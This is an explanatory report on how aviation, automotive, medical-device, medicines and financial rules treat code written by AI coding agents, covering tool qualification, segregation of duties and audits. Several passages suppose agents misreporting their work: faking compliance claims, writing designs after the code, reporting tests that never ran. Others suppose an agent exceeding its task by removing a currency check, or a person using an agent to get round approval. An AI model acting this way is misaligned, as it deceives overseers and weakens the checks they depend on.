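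The two answers give a *tool confidence level*. According to itemis' *Tool Qualification*, TI1 always leads to TCL1, as does TI2 with TD1, and a tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. TI2 with TD2 leads to TCL2, and TI2 with TD3 leads to TCL3. The name is a little misleading, since a higher level means that the firm needs more evidence before it can rely on the tool, not that it already has more confidence in it.

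If the three agents work on braking software, all of them are TI2 because each could let a dangerous error through. Siemens expects many conventional chip-design tools to be TI2 as well, so the required tool confidence level often depends on error detection.

If other people review a coding agent's code, a static analyser inspects it and an independent team tests it against the requirements, the firm has a fair case for rating the agent TD1 and therefore TCL1, the best rating. If the developers merge whatever passes the agent's own tests, the same agent is TD3 and TCL3.

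The test-writing agent is harder to rate. An engineer can easily notice a test that fails for no good reason, but a missing or empty test causes no visible trouble. Unless someone compares the tests with the requirements one by one, TD2 or TD3 seems right. The agent that judges results is probably TD3, since there may be no later check to catch a false "pass" before the code reaches the car. A conventional program that compares each result with an expected value fixed beforehand would improve the rating but make the agent largely unnecessary.

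ISO 26262 nearly reverses the aircraft grid, where the code-writing agent faces the strictest level. DO-178C ranks unchecked tools by the kind of error they could make, while ISO 26262 gives more weight to whether anyone would notice the error. The ISO 26262 approach is arguably more informative for coding agents, because it draws attention to the tests and verdicts that people are most tempted to accept unread.

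For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard offers four qualification methods: confidence from earlier use, evaluation of how the supplier developed the tool, validation of the tool, and development of the tool to a safety standard. Which methods it recommends most strongly depends partly on the product's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). ASILs also run from A to D, but D is the strictest.

### The argument from full verification

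Both standards therefore let a firm use an unqualified agent if the firm checks everything the agent produces. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes the rule for aerospace tools in general, which must be qualified if a firm relies on their output without fully verifying it manually.

In September 2026, EASA explicitly applied the rule to AI in a discussion paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities: "Tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification" (EASA, 2026). A firm that relies on unverified output in a safety-related activity should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The statement covers AI-based tools used by approved organisations but does not mention coding agents. It is not binding, but it is the clearest indication so far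 of how a major aviation regulator would treat coding agents.

There is a good argument that if the evidence is about the code, it should not matter who or what wrote it. DO-178C already works this way for human programmers. Whether their code can be approved for use in aircraft depends on whether it meets every objective, regardless of how skilled they are.

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Ladkin (2025), a specialist in system safety, is much more sceptical. Asked whether code "developed" by a language model could satisfy DO-178C, ISO 26262 or the industrial standard IEC 61508, Ladkin gives the quick answer "no". IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements for software, and a model might generate claims of compliance without meeting them. This is a good reason not to let an agent certify its own work, but it does not rule out using an agent to write the code while the firm's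 engineers produce and check the evidence. The standards make no provision for model-written code, as Ladkin points out, but they require the applicant to show compliance, whoever writes the code.

A more serious difficulty is that no set of checks finds every defect. If the author introduces $N$ defects and the checks miss a share $m$ of them, $N \times m$ defects remain. The qualification rule covers only the checks, which determine $m$. If $m$ stayed the same, an agent that introduced three times as many defects as a human team would leave three times as many behind, even with every objective met. But $m$ could also rise, because reviewers know from experience where people tend to make mistakes, and an agent may make them elsewhere. Agents could equally introduce fewer defects than people do. The argument from full verification holds only if $N \times m$ is no higher than before, and the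 standards include no way to measure it.

"Fully" is also ambiguous. If it means that the developer has met every objective for the software's level, code at level D can count as fully verified even if nobody has read it. If it means that someone has checked every line and every test, few firms are likely to do it as fast as agents write code. A reviewer who reads a plausible 200 lines an hour needs 50 hours for a 10,000-line change that an agent might finish in an afternoon. The firm can make the agent wait and lose much of the benefit, or the reviewer can read faster and miss more. An assessor could get some idea of which happened by dividing the lines reviewed by the hours logged.

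Seres, whose employer Astra Labs sells AI software for this kind of work, argues that continuous automated checks offset the cost of the extra reviews, but gives no measurements. Seres also points out that a firm can claim to have checked all the AI's output only if it knows what the AI produced. Engineers may use a model to write some requirements or tests without marking them as generated. In Seres's view, a firm that wants to use an unqualified model properly has to track everything the model generated and whether a person has reviewed it.

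A firm can use more agents to keep up with the checking, but a checking agent is also a tool, so its verdict counts as verification only if the firm has qualified the agent or someone verifies the verdict. Adding a third agent would raise the same problem, so the final check has to come from a person or a qualified tool. Qualified tools are available for measuring coverage and enforcing coding rules, and they can do much of the routine work. They can't determine whether a test expresses what the throttle requirement means. A second model might often judge this correctly, but it may share the first one's mistakes, and the firm would still have to qualify it or have someone verify its verdict.

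Car makers face a similar gap. According to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), assessment bodies such as TÜV and UL have not set formal criteria for accepting evidence generated by machine learning. The paper recommends that experts review all such evidence before it goes into an audit file. If they do, using an agent saves time on writing the evidence, but the experts still need time to understand it.

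### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Seres calls it "currently not feasible" to qualify language models, an option a firm might consider if checking everything is too slow. Charrier, an engineer at Wind River, which makes operating systems for aircraft, reaches much the same conclusion in *AI-Based Tooling* (2026). The main objection is that a model's results are probabilistic, while qualification calls for a predictable tool. Charrier also asks how the supplier trained the model and whether anyone can estimate its false alarms and misses or explain its decisions. Until the qualification standard changes, Charrier wants a human in the loop.

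The variation between runs makes an agent hard to qualify because qualification relies on trials. Under DO-330, the user writes down what the tool must do and then runs it to confirm that it does. Passing one trial shows only that an agent can succeed. To be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than a share $p$ of tasks, a firm needs $n$ trials without a failure, where $(1-p)^n \leq 0.05$, or roughly $n = 3/p$. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, the firm needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and someone has to judge each one correctly. The result would also hold only for tasks like those in the trials.

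A firm can reduce the variation in generated code by running a fixed model on its own computers and turning off random sampling. This makes the output more repeatable, but not necessarily predictable. A small change to the wording of a requirement could still produce quite different code, and the firm could not tell which wordings are safe without trying them.

At TQL-4 and above, a tool's requirements must cover every function it has, as Pothon explains, and someone must verify that the tool complies with them. Nobody can list every function of a general-purpose language model. TQL-5 is less demanding because the user only has to describe the functions the project needs. An agent with a single narrow task, such as drafting test procedures in a fixed format, is therefore the most plausible candidate for qualification, although it would still need the trials.

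The FAA's guidance on existing qualified tools calls for an impact analysis whenever the tool or its environment changes. The supplier of a hosted model can change the model, the harness or the standing instructions, and the firm using it may learn little about what changed. Even if the supplier disclosed every change, an impact analysis would be difficult, since nobody can trace a change in a model's billions of parameters to the tasks it affects. The firm would probably have to repeat the trials. The automotive method of relying on earlier use has the same problem, because the record of past projects is for the previous model. A firm could refuse updates, but its agent would fall further behind every few months.

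### What regulators and standards bodies are preparing

Most current rulemaking on AI in aviation concerns AI that runs in aircraft or air traffic control, and only a little of it concerns AI that writes ordinary software. EASA's Concept Paper on AI is an example. Proposed Issue 03, released in June and open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026), adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may not be present.

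EASA's first proposed regulations on AI, from November 2025, also cover systems that assist or work alongside people. The agency had not yet responded to comments on them in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. A separate strand of work on "trustworthy AI tools" may be the most relevant to coding agents. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists it in the agency's programme for 2024 to 2027.

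ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, slides from a June 2026 workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, describes a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 22440, with an annex on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The standard is mainly about the use of AI inside safety-related systems. Publishing it would not automatically change DO-178C or ISO 26262, which have their own rules for tools.

The FAA appears to have no published position on coding agents in certified software. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says to treat AI as a tool rather than a human, which suggests that a reviewing agent would not count as an independent person. Its *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applied only to the agency's own employees and contractors, and had a cancellation date of March 2026. An FAA list of work in progress (2026) includes a successor to the agency's 2017 circular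 on airborne software, but links it to a new document on off-the-shelf and open-source software. *BWB and AI* (2026), from the consultancy JDA Solutions, also finds no FAA rule on AI-based aircraft design, and predicts that the agency will hold AI's output to the existing requirements.

For now, a firm that wants an agent to write airborne code has to justify this for each project. It states in its certification plan which tools need qualification and why, and the authority can object. Some firms still follow DO-178B, the 1992 version of the standard. The FAA lets them keep their old processes for new software only if, among other conditions, their development environment has not changed significantly. If such a firm brought in a coding agent, it would have to show that this is not a significant change, or move to DO-178C.

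## What medical device and medicines rules require of generated code

IEC 62304, the main standard for medical device software, sets out what a manufacturer must plan, document and check. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device* explains that the standard defines processes and not development techniques. A manufacturer may therefore use a coding agent, as long as the agent's work goes through those processes. The standard has no equivalent of the aircraft industry's tool qualification levels.

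### Safety classes in IEC 62304

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in 2006 and amended it in 2015. AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016) is the American edition of the combined text. The standard rates criticality by safety class, which depends on the harm the software could contribute to. Class C covers possible death or serious injury, and class B covers possible less serious injury. Software is in class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if controls outside the software keep the risk acceptable.

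The class depends on risk management under another standard, ISO 14971. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how severe and how likely the harm is, adds controls and verifies that they work. But to set the class, it must assume that the software will fail. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, manufacturers tend to overlook that this assumption applies only to classification.

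A physical safeguard outside the software can lower the class. Suppose an agent writes the heater control for a machine that warms blood before a transfusion. Overheated blood can kill, so the software is class C. If a separate thermostat cuts the power before the blood overheats, whatever the software does, and the remaining risk is acceptable, the same code is class A.

The class determines much of the work, including what happens to each *unit*, the smallest part into which the manufacturer divides the software.

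| Task | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the work, write requirements, test the whole system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Document the architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verify each unit | No | Yes | Yes, with extra criteria |
| Test the units together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write a detailed design for each unit | No | No | Yes |
| Trace hazardous situations to causes in the software | Only for changes | Yes | Yes |

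At class A, as at level D in aircraft, generated code can go into a product without anyone reading it. At class B the manufacturer must verify every unit but can choose tests, code review or static analysis. If it chooses tests, it must also check that they are adequate, a useful safeguard when an agent wrote them. The standard sets no target for structural coverage and does not require an independent tester, although the FDA's 2002 principles call for independence.

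The extra criteria at class C include fault handling, the initialisation of variables, memory overflows and boundary conditions. Static analysis can find many uninitialised variables in an agent's code, but it can't show whether a boundary is in the right place, because that depends on the requirement, such as whether the infusion pump should accept exactly 600.

The detailed design is easier to fake. It should exist before the code and be precise enough to write the code from, but an agent can just as easily write the code first and then describe it. The resulting design will match the code, including its mistakes. An auditor could compare the dates of the design and the code in the change history. The Johner Institute doubts that requiring a detailed design makes sense even for human developers, since a unit is by definition something the manufacturer doesn't break down further.

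A manufacturer can also assign different classes to parts of one system if it can justify that they are separate enough. It could then limit the agent to class A parts, such as a screen that displays past treatments. The separation has to hold while the device runs, and the manufacturer would also need to block the agent from editing class C files.

### The second edition

A new edition of IEC 62304 is still years away. The committee's first attempt ended around the start of 2022, when its draft was withdrawn. A new committee draft in 2025 drew just under 1,500 comments, according to the Johner Institute, which in July 2026 expected another draft within weeks. The institute does not expect a final draft before 2028 and thinks publication may slip to 2029. Until the new edition is published, the 2006 text with its 2015 amendment applies, and the FDA also recognises this version.

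The current draft replaces the three classes with two levels, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026). Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and Level II to classes B and C. Under the proposed criteria, software qualifies for Level I only if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation. The blood warmer's software might then move from class A to Level II, because it can still cause overheating even though the thermostat limits the danger. Members of the German committee are discussing whether manufacturers could keep something like the distinction between classes B and C within Level II.

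The new edition of IEC 62304 is unlikely to settle how to treat coding agents. According to Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, which announces a talk by a member of the drafting group, the drafters deliberately kept AI a small part of the edition. The annex on health software that contains AI in the July 2026 working draft has no mandatory requirements. The draft scope in BSI's *Medical device software* also excludes the validation of tools used to design devices.

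### Is generated code "software of unknown provenance"?

IEC 62304, as quoted by MedDeviceGuide, defines software of unknown provenance (SOUP) as either off-the-shelf software, which is already developed, generally available and not made for the device, or previously developed software that lacks "adequate records of the development processes".

Generated code arguably counts as SOUP, because the model learned to program from code the manufacturer has never seen and nobody can reconstruct where a particular line came from. SOUP can also come from inside the company. Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* mentions a code snippet from another project in the same organisation as a possible example.

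The case against is stronger for code that an agent writes under the manufacturer's development plan. This code is neither off the shelf nor previously developed, because the agent writes it for this device. The definition refers to records of the development process, such as the requirement, design, reviews and test results, and the manufacturer can keep all of these when an agent writes the code. No standard requires a manufacturer to record how a human programmer thought of a line.

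The choice matters because SOUP is in some ways the easier category. Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues explain in *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (2021) that the developer's design and implementation duties do not apply to SOUP. The manufacturer records the item's name, supplier and version. For class B and C software, the manufacturer also specifies what the item must do and what it needs to run, checks any published list of known defects and considers what would happen if the item failed.

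These controls make some sense for Linux, whose many users find and report defects, but a function that an agent has just written has no other users and no list of known defects. A manufacturer that classifies the function as SOUP avoids detailed design and unit verification, with almost nothing in their place. It would also benefit from having kept poor records. A note in the standard limits this by barring manufacturers from classifying a device's whole software system as SOUP.

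If the code counts as the manufacturer's own, every task for its safety class applies. This reading is safer and, for new code, fits the definition better. It requires more work, since at class C someone must produce and verify a design for each unit, however quickly the agent wrote the code.

A prototype is a harder case. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) imagines cardiologists who used a language model to write a program that detects early heart failure from a wearable heart monitor. If a company later wants to sell it, the program is previously developed software without adequate records, so it fits the definition of SOUP. (The standard's separate provisions for legacy software do not help, because they cover products already on the market.)

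Innolitics, which sells this service, proposes to keep the prototype's code, document its requirements and hazards, test it, and add a "wrapper" that checks its inputs and outputs. The wrapper can reject a corrupted heart recording but not a wrong diagnosis that looks plausible, so most of the assurance would have to come from the tests. Innolitics treats only the third-party libraries as software of unknown provenance (SOUP). It argues for keeping the prototype mainly because a rewrite could take a year or more. That argument is weaker if an agent can rewrite the program from approved requirements, with the records in place from the start.

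Third-party packages that an agent adds are SOUP under any interpretation of the term, and BioT's *Vibe Coding in Medical Devices* recommends treating them that way. An agent can add a package with one line in a configuration file, so the manufacturer needs an automatic check that compares the package lists before and after each change. This check would miss a publicly available function that the model reproduced from its training data in a new file.

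### Device code, quality-system tools and the FDA application

Besides verifying the device's code, a manufacturer must validate the software it uses in its quality system, such as a complaints database or a system for approving documents. Clause 4.1.6 of ISO 13485, the standard for device makers' quality management systems, requires this validation before first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with an effort proportionate to the risk. The clause has also been binding in the United States since the new quality system regulation took effect in February 2026.

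Whether a coding agent falls under the clause depends on what it does. If it only drafts code that engineers verify, there is little reason to treat it as quality-system software. If it maintains the traceability records or decides whether a review is complete, it performs a quality-system task, and the manufacturer should validate it for that task. The manufacturer still has to verify the device code that a validated agent writes.

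Generated code can also become quality-system software. For example, an engineer might ask an agent for a script that sorts customer complaints by urgency. The script never runs in a device, but if it classifies reports of overheated blood as minor, the manufacturer may learn of a dangerous defect too late. Agents make such scripts easy to produce, so a manufacturer may soon have many that nobody has listed or validated.

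The third duty is to document the software in an application to sell the device. In its 2023 guidance on these applications, the FDA asks for a description of the software, its requirements, its architecture, the risk analysis, test results and any known defects that remain. At the Enhanced documentation level, it also asks for the design specification and detailed reports of unit and integration tests.

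Innolitics writes that the FDA receives only documents that describe the code, never the code itself. A reviewer can't tell from these documents whether an agent wrote a convincing report of a test that never ran, so FDA clearance is weak evidence about the quality of particular lines of code. The manufacturer should keep the original test logs for inspectors.

### Computer Software Assurance

The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (February 2026) is nonbinding guidance on how to validate the software that device makers use in their factories and quality systems. It replaced a version from September 2025. It does not cover the software in the device, so a manufacturer could not properly cite it to justify lighter testing of pump code written by an agent.

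Under this guidance, the manufacturer first states what it will use the software for. It then considers whether that use poses what the FDA calls high process risk, meaning that a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably endangers patients. High-risk uses call for more rigorous testing, such as scripted tests with steps and expected results written in advance. For other uses, a tester may explore the software without a script. The manufacturer records the intended use, the risk, the testing and its results, and who did the work.

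An agent might write two scripts for the blood warmer's factory, one that decides whether each finished machine passes its temperature test and one that charts the month's results. The first is high risk because a mistake could send a dangerous machine to a hospital, so its tests should include readings from machines known to be faulty. The charting script needs much less testing. But if a manager starts using the chart to decide which machines to recall, the script's intended use has changed and the manufacturer has to assess its risk again.

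The approach suits generated scripts fairly well because it puts the effort where a failure would do harm, whoever wrote the code. However, Craven (2025) reported in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* that the FDA did not address some industry concerns about validating certain kinds of software and tools.

### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA appears to have published no guidance on using coding agents to write device software, and no warning letter about such code. The closest case is *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a letter dated 2 April to a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and master production records.

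The FDA wrote that the company broke the rules by not reviewing these documents. It also found that the company had never carried out process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The company replied that it did not know about this requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it. If production resumes, an authorised person from the company's quality unit must review and clear anything an agent produces for these purposes.

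According to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), this was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. A compliance consultant quoted there called it the first to discuss AI in quality systems in detail. The law firm DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes it as the first time the FDA cited a drug maker under the manufacturing rules for relying improperly on AI. The letter is weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a well-run company that uses AI, because the inspector also found insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released drugs without testing them for microbes.

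The missing process validation is the most relevant part for software. A reviewer could have found every document the agent wrote accurate and still missed that a required activity was absent. The same can happen when an agent drafts a software development plan and leaves out, for example, the analysis of known defects in software of unknown provenance (SOUP). To catch the omission, the reviewer has to compare the plan with the standard.

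An inspector who finds that nobody verified a unit of code can cite the missing verification without asking who or what wrote the code. The absence of warning letters about generated code therefore doesn't show that device makers use agents well.

### Medicines manufacturing and Annex 22

Medicine makers in the European Union follow rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). Annex 22, a planned addition to these rules that deals with AI, is not yet in force. In June 2026, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting of European medicines regulators, gave early 2027 as the planned publication date. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* also describes the annex as a draft.

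PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers AI models used in manufacturing where they directly affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability. It applies only to models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, language models should not be used in these critical applications. In less critical ones, a qualified person must make sure their output is suitable.

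This exclusion may be dropped. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) reports that responses to a 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, and the agency held a workshop on possible safeguards on 30 June and 1 July. Among other things, it asked experts whether generative AI should stay barred from some critical decisions whatever the safeguards.

As drafted, Annex 22 does not seem to cover ordinary generated code. It applies to models that gained their abilities from training data "rather than being explicitly programmed". If an agent writes a program to calculate how much active ingredient goes into each batch of tablets, the finished program is explicit code with no model in it. It can also give the same answer every time, so the draft's main reason for excluding language models does not apply to it.

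The answer could change if the agent keeps working after the program goes into use. If the agent adjusts the dosing program between batches without anyone approving the changes, the language model is arguably part of a critical manufacturing application, which the draft says it should not be, even though ordinary code still performs each calculation.

Generated code that falls outside Annex 22 must still meet Annex 11, the general rules on computerised systems, which regulators last substantially updated in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. Annex 11 requires manufacturers to validate their systems and control changes to them. For custom-built systems, it also calls for a formal assessment of quality and performance at every stage of the life cycle. A dosing program written by an agent is custom-built, so the manufacturer would need records of how it specified, built and checked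 the program, in addition to a successful test of the finished program.

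## What financial rules require of generated code

Financial rules contain little about how code should be designed or how thoroughly tests must exercise it. They mostly govern how a firm changes its software, including who may make a change, who must approve it and what record remains. Three sets of rules matter most to banks, and all three are older than the spread of coding agents:

- Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law of 2002, covers the controls behind a listed company's accounts.
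- The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial firms.
- PCI DSS, a security standard that the card companies impose by contract, covers firms that handle payment card data.

Much of what financial rules require rests on segregation of duties, meaning that one person makes a change and another approves it. The second person can catch mistakes, and a dishonest employee would need an accomplice to get a change approved. Coding agents complicate this because an agent can make or approve the change in place of one of the two people.

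### What the three sets of rules require

Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, management reports every year on whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. At larger companies, the external auditor also gives an opinion, following *AS 2201*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB. Neither the law nor the standard prescribes how to review code. The company chooses its controls, and the auditor tests the important ones, including the general controls over program changes and access to programs.

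The auditor must test a control directly and cannot infer that it works from the absence of errors in the accounts. A bank therefore cannot defend approving code that nobody read by pointing out that its agent has never caused a misstatement. Under the standard, a control is also deficient if the person who performs it lacks the competence to do so effectively.

DORA's detailed requirements are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024). Article 17 covers every change to software, hardware or security settings, and requires the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. The firm must also document the purpose and expected outcome of each change and prepare a way to reverse it.

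Article 16 requires a firm to test each system before use and after maintenance, with more testing for more critical systems. The firm must also review source code using both static testing (without running the program) and dynamic testing (while running it), and act on the vulnerabilities it finds. These duties extend, in proportion to the risk, to software that employees build outside the IT department, so DORA covers a pricing tool that a trader at an EU bank makes with an agent.

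PCI DSS requirement 6.2.3 requires firms to review all custom software before release but lets them use manual or automated methods, or both, according to the text reproduced in WithPCI's *Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released into production*. The requirement is often taken to mean that someone other than the author must review all code, but that rule is in sub-requirement 6.2.3.1 and applies only to manual reviews. According to WithPCI's *If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, the reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know secure coding, and management must approve the change. Someone formally accountable for releases counts as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so a manual review takes three people.

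### A person changes a payment limit

A hypothetical EU bank, also listed in New York, has a system that pays shops the money from their customers' card purchases. One employee can release a payment of up to €50,000 alone, but a larger payment needs a second employee's approval. The bank wants to raise this limit to €100,000. The system also stores card numbers, so all three sets of rules apply.

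| Step | Who acts | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Head of payments | Purpose, scope, timing and expected result |
| Code and tests | Developer A | The changed lines, under A's login, and the test results |
| Review | Developer B | B's comments and the exact version B read |
| Approval | Release manager | Approval of that version, dated before the release |
| Release | Deployment program | The version released, the time and the plan for reversing it |

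Developer A is the author. Developer B may use an agent to look for mistakes, but B is still the reviewer, and the log identifies each person by their own login.

An auditor would start from a list of everything released during the year. The list should come from the deployment program, because a list of approved requests would omit any change made without a request. The auditor then picks a sample and checks that someone tested and approved each change in the right order. Software can do much of this. Microsoft's *SOX Change Management Testing Agent* describes two AI agents that produce tables of testing, approvals and sequencing for auditors. A PCI DSS assessor also examines evidence of changes and interviews staff to confirm that manual reviews took place.

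The auditor has another reason to look at this change, because the limit is a control that stops a single employee from sending a large sum to a false account. Under PCAOB rules, an auditor can test an automated control once and rely on the result in later years, a practice called benchmarking, if the automated control has not changed and the controls over program changes are effective. Once the bank changes the limit, the auditor has to test it again.

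### An agent makes the same change

Now suppose developer A gives the request to an agent, which edits the code, writes tests and opens a pull request. While raising the limit, the agent tidies the surrounding code and removes a currency conversion. The program now compares the payment amount with 100,000, whatever the currency. One employee can therefore release a payment of 90,000 Kuwaiti dinars, worth more than €200,000. The agent's tests all use euros, so they pass.

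#### Who is the author?

A literal reading of the PCI DSS rule would let developer A review this change, since the agent wrote the code and A is an individual other than the author. One person and a program would then do what previously took two people. COSO, whose internal control framework many companies use for section 404, describes a similar arrangement in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). Its example of human–AI collaboration is a programmer who uses generative AI to write code and then reviews it. A's review would be a useful first check, but it would not be independent, because A chose the instructions and may interpret them the same way the agent did.

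It is safer to treat a developer who asks an agent for code as the author of that code. The security firm atsec does this with its own staff, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *The AI Exchange*. Its policy does not allow AI tools to be authors and makes the human author responsible for everything produced with them. Under DORA, the question of authorship mostly doesn't arise, because the developer belongs to the function that implements the change whether they typed the code or asked an agent for it.

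The risk of fraud is another reason not to let the person who instructs an agent approve its code. The PCAOB warns that people can get around controls by colluding, but segregation of duties at least means they need an accomplice. If one person can tell an agent to raise a limit and then approve the change as its "independent" reviewer, that person can get around the control alone.

#### May a second agent review the change?

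A bank can probably satisfy PCI DSS requirement 6.2.3 by having a second agent review the first agent's code, because the requirement permits automated review and doesn't say that an automated reviewer must be independent of the author. If the bank uses no manual review, the conditions in 6.2.3.1 on reviewers and management approval don't apply. Other parts of PCI DSS still require the bank to approve changes.

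The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* would close most of this gap, but they are only guidance. Under the principles, an AI system may contribute to a management approval decision but should not give the approval itself, because it cannot accept responsibility. It may create, test and deploy software, but a person should be involved in the overall process. For some work, such as installing patches, the Council accepts that a person might give blanket approval in advance, after a suitable risk analysis. Blanket approval for changes to payment limits would defeat the purpose of the limits.

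Under DORA, a second agent could carry out part of the source code review, but the approving function must still be independent. Two agents are not meaningfully independent if the same developer can edit the instructions of both. COSO recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its output. At the bank, developer A should therefore have no access to the reviewing agent's settings.

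Compliance with Sarbanes-Oxley depends on whether the control works. COSO distinguishes between relying on AI and merely using it. If the release manager approves the change based only on the reviewing agent's report, the bank is relying on the agent, and COSO expects the bank to keep the prompt, configuration, model version and other evidence that the control worked. If developer B checks the change again, the bank may need less evidence about the agent. The distinction is reasonable but hard to audit, because B's approval looks the same in the log whether B checked the code or only read the agent's summary.

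#### Whose identity does the log record?

The European Commission's standards call for unique identification of both people and systems, and allow shared accounts only in exceptional cases. The PCI Security Standards Council likewise recommends giving an AI system its own revocable credentials and holding one person responsible for its actions. The log for a code change should therefore record the agent and its model version, the developer who instructed it, and the people who reviewed and approved the change.

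Giving the agent its own login, as BNY does, makes this possible, but two identities in a log do not prove that two people took part. Many firms have a program that blocks a release if the author and the approver are the same. If the agent is the author, the person who instructed it can approve the change and the program will let it through. To catch this, the program needs to compare the approver with the person who gave the agent its instructions.

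DORA also requires firms to protect their logs, including records of changes, against tampering and deletion, so the bank cannot rely on logs that the agent could edit.

#### What would an auditor sample?

The auditor would begin with the same documents as before and add the agent's permissions. The agent's settings determine whether it can release code without approval, and the auditor can test this by trying to have it release unapproved code.

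It is much harder to tell whether an approval reflects a real review. Suppose nobody read the code in one approval out of 20. A random sample of 25 changes would contain no such approval about 28% of the time ($0.95^{25} \approx 0.28$). Even if the sample did contain one, its paperwork would look like the rest. An auditor could learn more by asking the reviewer to explain a change. The guidance in WithPCI's copy of the standard notes that code review is tiring and most effective in small amounts, and recommends monitoring reviewers' workload. In the example, a reviewer who wondered about payments in dinars would have found the missing currency conversion, which a complete audit trail would not have revealed.

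If a reviewing agent serves as a control, the auditor probably can't benchmark it. The PCAOB allows benchmarking because fully automated controls generally don't break down through human failure. A reviewing agent is automated, but its verdict on the same code can vary between runs, so the auditor would have to sample its reviews, much as they would a human reviewer's.

Benchmarking suits applications that rarely change, so agents may also make it less useful for ordinary controls. Yadav (2026) argues in *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure* that payment code can now be rewritten faster than anyone can check its reliability. If agents change the payment system every week, the auditor will have to confirm more often that the limit still works, and the bank will pay for the extra testing.

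#### Changes outside the usual route

Banks often store values such as a payment limit in a table that the program reads, rather than in the code, so an agent with access to the database could raise the limit without opening a pull request. The PCAOB similarly notes that a program that calculates interest depends on the integrity of its rate table. COSO gives the example of an AI system that posts accounting entries automatically when its confidence is above a threshold. In that example, any change to the threshold needs approval from several people, logged evidence and a check of a sample of entries afterwards. The bank could apply the same procedure to its payment limit.

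Emergencies are another exception. DORA lets a firm make an urgent change first and assess and approve it afterwards, with adequate safeguards. If someone discovers the currency defect at night, an agent could have a correction ready in minutes, and the bank may be tempted to let the agent release it on its own. The PCI Security Standards Council accepts autonomous action when it is "fail-secure", such as isolating a system during an attack. By that reasoning, an agent might stop large payments until morning but should not raise a limit. The Council warns that attackers could also exploit this autonomy to shut down a service.

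### Is a coding agent a "model"?

Banks use "model risk" to mean the danger of relying on a faulty model, such as one that underestimates how many borrowers will default. US regulators have had guidance on this risk since 2011. If a coding agent counted as a model, a bank following the guidance would validate the agent and monitor its results.

On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A coding agent does not fit this definition well, because it works statistically but produces code, not estimates. In any case, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the new guidance, calling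 them "novel and rapidly evolving".

Whether the guidance applies to code that an agent writes depends on what the code does. The payment limit is not a model, because the guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no basis in statistical or financial theory. But a program that estimates loan defaults is a model, and the guidance applies whether an agent or a person wrote it.

The exclusion of agents matters less than it might seem, because the guidance is not enforceable and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the excluded tools are still subject to general risk management and governance expectations for banks. However, the exclusion leaves banks without guidance they might have used. Model validation would suit an agent that reviews code quite well, since a bank could compare the agent's verdicts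 with defects found later. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that the agencies have left bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. In April the agencies said they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general wants a much more active approach. In September 2026 the group called on Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately, warning of a potential threat to the financial system, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led incident response with public findings, safety decisions free of the profit motive, international cooperation on the pace of development,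 and no federal override of state laws.

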